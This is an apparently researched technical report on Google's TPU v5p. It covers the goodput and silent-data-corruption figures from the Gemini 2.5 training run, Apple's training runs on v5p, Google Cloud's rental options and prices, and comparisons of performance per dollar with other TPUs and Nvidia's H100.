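The true number of errors could be higher than 15, because an error too small to affect the measurements would not trigger a replay, and a chip that made the same error twice might pass the replay. TPUs before Ironwood, including v5p, relied on software checks, and there is some evidence that such checks miss defects. Jouppi and colleagues write that Ironwood has a circuit that repeats a random sample of its vector operations, and that this circuit has found faulty chips that every other test had missed.

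Google expected silent data corruption (SDC) to affect Gemini 1.0 training every week or two. For the Gemini 2.5 run, 15 corrupted steps in 100,000 would mean more than one a day if each step took ten seconds, which is only an assumption. This doesn't show that v5p chips make more errors than v4 chips, because the later run was larger and had better detection.

### What the 93 percent goodput figure includes

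The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run's time computing. About half of the remaining 6.6 percent went to reorganizing after failures, and half to rare cases in which reorganizing didn't work. Reorganizing took about two minutes an hour, enough for four 30-second interruptions, which fits Google's description of several failures an hour.

Jouppi and colleagues round the figure to 93 percent and call it goodput, meaning the rate of effective training progress. They compare it with 97 percent for Gemini 1.0. But Google defined the earlier figure more strictly, as the share of elapsed time spent "computing useful new steps". In the 2.5 run, about 4.5 percent of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks, in which developers returned to an earlier version of the model to investigate a problem. The 93 percent includes that repeated work. Without it, the figure is:

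0.934 × (1 − 0.045) ≈ 0.89

By the stricter definition, goodput was about 89 percent, assuming that repeated steps took as long as new ones. That is further below 97 percent than the published figure, but comparing the two percentages isn't a fair test of v4 against v5p, because more hardware means more failures and the rollbacks were for debugging the model. Software also makes a large difference. For Gemini 1.0, Google recovered from failures by using spare copies of the model in the chips' memory instead of reloading it from storage, and goodput on its largest job rose from 85 to 97 percent.

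Goodput also differs from MFU because a chip counts as computing even if most of its matrix units are idle. Google does not report MFU for the 2.5 run. If MFU was 50 percent during computation, useful new steps would have used about 45 percent of the system's peak capacity over the whole run.

In *AI Hypercomputer* (2026), Google Cloud advertised goodput of "up to 97%" for the newer TPU 8t. That is a best case, whereas the Gemini 2.5 figure is an average over a long run.

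### Apple's training runs

Apple described its first runs on v5p in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024). The paper covers two models behind Apple Intelligence features, a small one that runs on the user's device and a larger one that runs on servers. Apple trained the on-device model on one slice of 2,048 v5p chips. It trained the server model on 8,192 of the older v4 chips, in eight slices of 1,024, at an MFU of about 52 percent.

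Apple doesn't give the length of the on-device run, but a rough estimate is possible. The model has 2.73 billion parameters, and its core training stage covered 6.3 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token and an assumed MFU of 50 percent:

- Operations needed: 6 × 2.73 billion × 6.3 trillion ≈ 1.03 × 10²³
- Useful operations per second: 2,048 × 459 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷
- Time: about 220,000 seconds, or 2.5 days

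Two later stages, totaling 1.1 trillion tokens, would add about 11 hours. The estimate also leaves out much of the work of producing the model. Apple first trained a model with 6.4 billion parameters from scratch, then pruned it by removing less useful parts. If the larger model was also trained on 6.3 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about six days at the same speed on the same number of chips. Apple then used distillation, in which the small model is trained partly on the predictions of a larger "teacher" model, and running the teacher also took computing time. The whole process therefore probably took several times as much computing as the core stage.

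A year later, Apple moved its server model to v5p, training the new version on 13.4 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips in four slices of 2,048 (Apple, 2025). The 2024 server model used the same number of chips, but their combined peak was 2.3 exaFLOPS, compared with 3.8 for the v5p chips. The four slices would fit in one pod, though Apple doesn't say whether they shared one.

Like Google, Apple sent only data-parallel traffic between slices, and in 2024 it said this was because the network between them is slower. Apple also reduced communication by building the new model from several smaller networks, called tracks, that exchange results only after each block of layers. With four layers per block, tracks need one exchange where ordinary tensor parallelism needs eight, a reduction of 87.5 percent.

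Apple reports "93% good output" for this run and credits the fault tolerance of its AXLearn software. It doesn't define "good output", which could be measured in time, steps or tokens and might include repeated work. The figure matches Google's, but the two may not be comparable. Apple's result still suggests that a customer could keep more than 8,000 rented v5p chips productive for most of a long run.

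Neither company gives enough detail to calculate how much computation its largest v5p run used. Google omits the number of pods, the size of the model, the amount of training data and the length of the run. Its description would fit two pods running for one month or ten pods running for four months, though the second run would use 20 times as much computation. Apple gives the number of chips and training tokens for its 2025 server model and describes the architecture, but omits the parameter count. Neither company reports what its run cost.

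Outsiders also can't check these figures as they can check MLPerf results. Jouppi and colleagues cite their own company's numbers for the Gemini 2.5 run. Apple doesn't sell TPUs, so it has less reason to present v5p favorably, but it too is describing its own engineering.

In the launch post, a researcher at Salesforce, another early customer, said that v5p trained the company's models up to twice as fast as v4. Salesforce was not yet using 8-bit integers, so the result supports the estimate that 16-bit training is roughly 1.9 times as fast on v5p.

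## How Google Cloud customers get v5p, and at what price

At launch, Vahdat and Lohmeyer told customers who wanted v5p to contact their Google Cloud account manager. On April 9, 2024, Lohmeyer announced general availability, meaning that Google sold and supported the chip as a regular product. In late November 2026, Google Cloud still offered v5p in three places: Council Bluffs, Iowa; Columbus, Ohio; and Eemshaven in the Netherlands.

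Google has stopped promoting v5p but still supports it. By mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's main product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, featured six newer TPUs but not v5p. The November 9 entry in Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes* lists v5p among the chips that work with Pathways on Cloud, the customer version of the system that coordinated Google's Gemini 2.5 training run. If a slice fails, Pathways on Cloud can also continue the job without it.

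Google will probably keep renting out v5p for years. It still rents out TPU v3, which became generally available in January 2019. In September 2026, Google Cloud's list of features it was dropping from Compute Engine, its service for renting virtual machines, included four old Nvidia chips but no TPUs. Google gave a year's notice for each of the Nvidia chips.

### What a customer rents

The smallest unit customers can rent is a virtual machine with four v5p chips, 208 virtual processors and 448 GB of ordinary memory. For bigger jobs, customers combine these machines into slices. Above 64 chips, each side of a slice must be a multiple of four chips. The largest slice Google Cloud allows is 16×16×24, which is 6,144 chips on 1,536 virtual machines.

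That limit is 96 of a pod's 140 cubes, or 69 percent of its chips. Google doesn't explain it. One plausible reason is that it leaves 44 cubes for other customers and for replacing broken hardware.

With Multislice, a customer can use up to 18,432 chips, the equivalent of three of the largest slices and slightly more than two full pods. Only the slower data center network connects the slices. Google seems to have divided the full pods it used for Gemini 2.5 into slices as well, so its main advantage over customers was probably the total number of chips, not the size of each slice.

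For slices of one cube or more, Google by default routes data around faulty optical links and switches. This makes it easier to find a working slice but temporarily slows the network between the chips, so the slice may run below full speed.

### Ways to pay

Google sells the same chips under several arrangements, which differ in price and in how sure the customer can be of getting them. Google Cloud's *Plan TPUs in GKE* explains most of the rules. The Flex-start and Calendar prices in the table come from a September 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*, and the on-demand and commitment prices come from a 2024 copy of Google Cloud's TPU page.

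| Option | Price per chip-hour | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | $4.20 | Start whenever chips are free, with no guarantee that any will be |
| Calendar mode | $2.94 | Reserve 1 to 90 days from a chosen date and pay for the whole period |
| Flex-start | $2.10 | Wait until chips are free, keep them for up to seven days and pay for the time used |
| One-year commitment | $2.94 | Pay for the full year |
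| Three-year commitment | $1.89 | Pay for all three years |
| Spot | Varies | Google can take the chips back with 30 seconds' warning |

The on-demand price was probably still $4.20 in September 2026, because the v5p Flex-start price is exactly half of that and the Calendar price exactly 70 percent, and v5e's prices follow the same pattern. The other prices change more often. Google Cloud can change spot prices once a day, Flex-start prices once a week and Calendar prices once a month. It had also scheduled an update of Flex-start and Calendar prices for November 2026, so the table may be out of date.

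At the on-demand price, a four-chip machine costs $16.80 an hour. The largest slice costs about $25,800 an hour, or $18.6 million for 30 days. A more typical job might resemble the core training stage of Apple's on-device model, which would take an estimated 61 hours on 2,048 chips and cost roughly $530,000 on demand, $370,000 in Calendar mode or $260,000 with Flex-start. Apple may have paid less, since large customers often negotiate their own rates.

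A three-year commitment is cheaper than on-demand rental if the customer uses the chips more than 45 percent of the time, and cheaper than Flex-start only if they are in use more than 90 percent of the time. A one-year commitment costs more per hour than Flex-start even with constant use, so the customer pays extra for an assured supply.

Calendar mode gives customers the one-year price without a one-year contract, but TPU customers had to wait for it. Vahdat and Lohmeyer advertised both Calendar and Flex-start in December 2023 as part of AI Hypercomputer. In April 2024, Lohmeyer described Calendar mode only for GPUs. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*, TPU customers got a trial version of Flex-start in March 2025 and of Calendar mode that May, 17 months after the December 2023 announcement. Google Cloud's *SKU Groups* dates the Flex-start billing entries for v5p in Columbus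 and Iowa to May 2025.

### Performance per dollar

A v5p chip cost 1.30 times as much as a v4 chip at launch. Google claimed that it trained models 2.8 times as fast, which would give customers about 2.15 times as much training per dollar. That speedup seems to depend on 8-bit arithmetic, though. Google's researchers reported a twofold speedup, which would give about 1.5 times as much training per dollar.

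Vahdat and Lohmeyer put the cheaper v5e's performance per dollar at 2.3 times that of v4, slightly better than v5p's best case.

| Relative to v4 = 1 | TPU v4 | TPU v5e | TPU v5p |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price per chip-hour | $3.22 | $1.20 | $4.20 |
| Peak BF16 arithmetic per dollar | 1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Chip memory per dollar | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Training speed per dollar, from Google's claims | 1 | 2.3 | 2.15 |

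Google's claims for v5e and v5p come from different tests, and MLCommons had not verified the v4 results behind the v5e figure. Still, a customer whose model fitted comfortably on v5e had little financial reason to choose v5p. Customers who paid more for v5p got more memory per chip and much larger slices, which matter most for big models.

v5p looks better against Nvidia's H100 on price than on speed. In September 2026, Google's Flex-start price for a machine with eight H100s worked out to $4.79 per H100, more than twice the price of a v5p chip. In Apple's tests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the H100 was at most 49 percent faster. At those prices, a dollar buys about 1.2 million tokens of training on v5p, about 50 percent more than the 0.8 million it buys on the H100.

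That advantage depends on the booking method and the number format. Google charged $5.20 per H100 in Calendar mode, which cuts v5p's lead to 18 percent. In the 8-bit MLPerf test, where the H100 was about twice as fast, the two cost nearly the same with Flex-start, and the H100 was about 18 percent cheaper in Calendar mode. These comparisons combine older speed tests with 2026 prices and cover only Google's rates, so they may not hold for a customer who can rent H100s for less elsewhere.

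### What customers have said

Most of the public praise for v5p comes from customers Google chose to quote. Salesforce reported a speedup of up to two times over v4 but didn't say which models it had tested or how. Erik Nijkamp, the Salesforce researcher quoted in the launch post, also said moving from v4 was easy for a team already using JAX.

Lightricks, which makes image and video software, used v5p to train a video model. Yoav HaCohen, who led its generative AI research, said in the launch post that the chip's large memory let the company do this without splitting the model into separate processes. Four months later, in Lohmeyer's announcement, HaCohen reported training image and video models 2.5 times as fast as on v4. That speedup is larger than the increase in either peak arithmetic or memory bandwidth, but v5p also has three times the memory of v4. If the models barely fit on v4,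 the extra memory could explain much of the difference.

A later testimonial on Google's product page suggests that Lightricks ran into scalability limits early on. The company increased its daily training steps by 40 percent after moving its code to JAX, and Google credits the move with "overcoming previous scalability limits". The testimonial doesn't include the TPU version, so it may concern a newer chip, but it is consistent with Apple's finding that PyTorch software performed much worse than JAX software on v5p.

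Apple's engineers were more critical. In their AXLearn paper, Lee and colleagues describe TPU capacity as limited and cloud failures as opaque. Customers can see that a rented machine has stopped working, but they usually can't inspect the hardware to find out why. Apple also refuses to depend on one supplier, so AXLearn runs on Nvidia's chips as well as Google's. The engineers' account deserves more weight than the quotes in Google's posts because they wrote it for their own paper and had used thousands of v5p chips.

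Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts in July 2026 that Google remained in a "supply-constrained environment", according to Redress Compliance's *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good*. Redress Compliance sells advice on negotiating with Google, so it has an interest in stressing the shortage, but the remark comes from an earnings call. Ashkenazi was describing Google's computing capacity in general, and v5p may be easier to get than newer chips. Vahdat wrote in November 2026 that Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms and universities, but didn't say how many used v5p.

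### When v5p still makes sense

Customers can now rent two newer generations, Trillium and Ironwood. The table's on-demand prices for both come from Redress Compliance. Spheron, a cloud vendor, wrote in an undated post that Google had not published an Ironwood price, but that post may predate Redress Compliance's figures.

| | TPU v5p | Trillium | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally available | April 2024 | December 2024 | March 2026 |
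| On-demand price per chip-hour | $4.20 | $2.70 | $12.00 |
| Largest slice in GKE Autopilot, where Google manages the machines | 6,144 chips | 256 chips | 2,048 chips |
| Zones in late November 2026 | 3 | 8 | 2, both in the US |

For most new projects, one of these chips is probably the better choice. Google claimed that Trillium trains large language models with up to 2.5 times v5p's performance per dollar. Trillium's lower price and the 8 percent lead that XPU.pub found in MLPerf imply about 1.7 times. Google Cloud advertises ten times v5p's peak performance for Ironwood, but that figure relies on 8-bit arithmetic. In BF16 the ratio is about five, at 2.9 times the price, so Ironwood offers about 1.7 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar. The eighth-generation TPUs that Google announced in 2026 were still "coming soon" in mid-November. A customer might still prefer v5p to Trillium for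 a model that needs thousands of chips on one fast network, or for v5p's 95 GiB of memory per chip, about three times Trillium's. The case for v5p over Ironwood is weaker, since 2,048 Ironwood chips have a higher combined peak than 6,144 v5p chips. The reasons are mainly practical, such as code already tuned for v5p, v5p chips that happen to be available, or data that has to stay in Europe.
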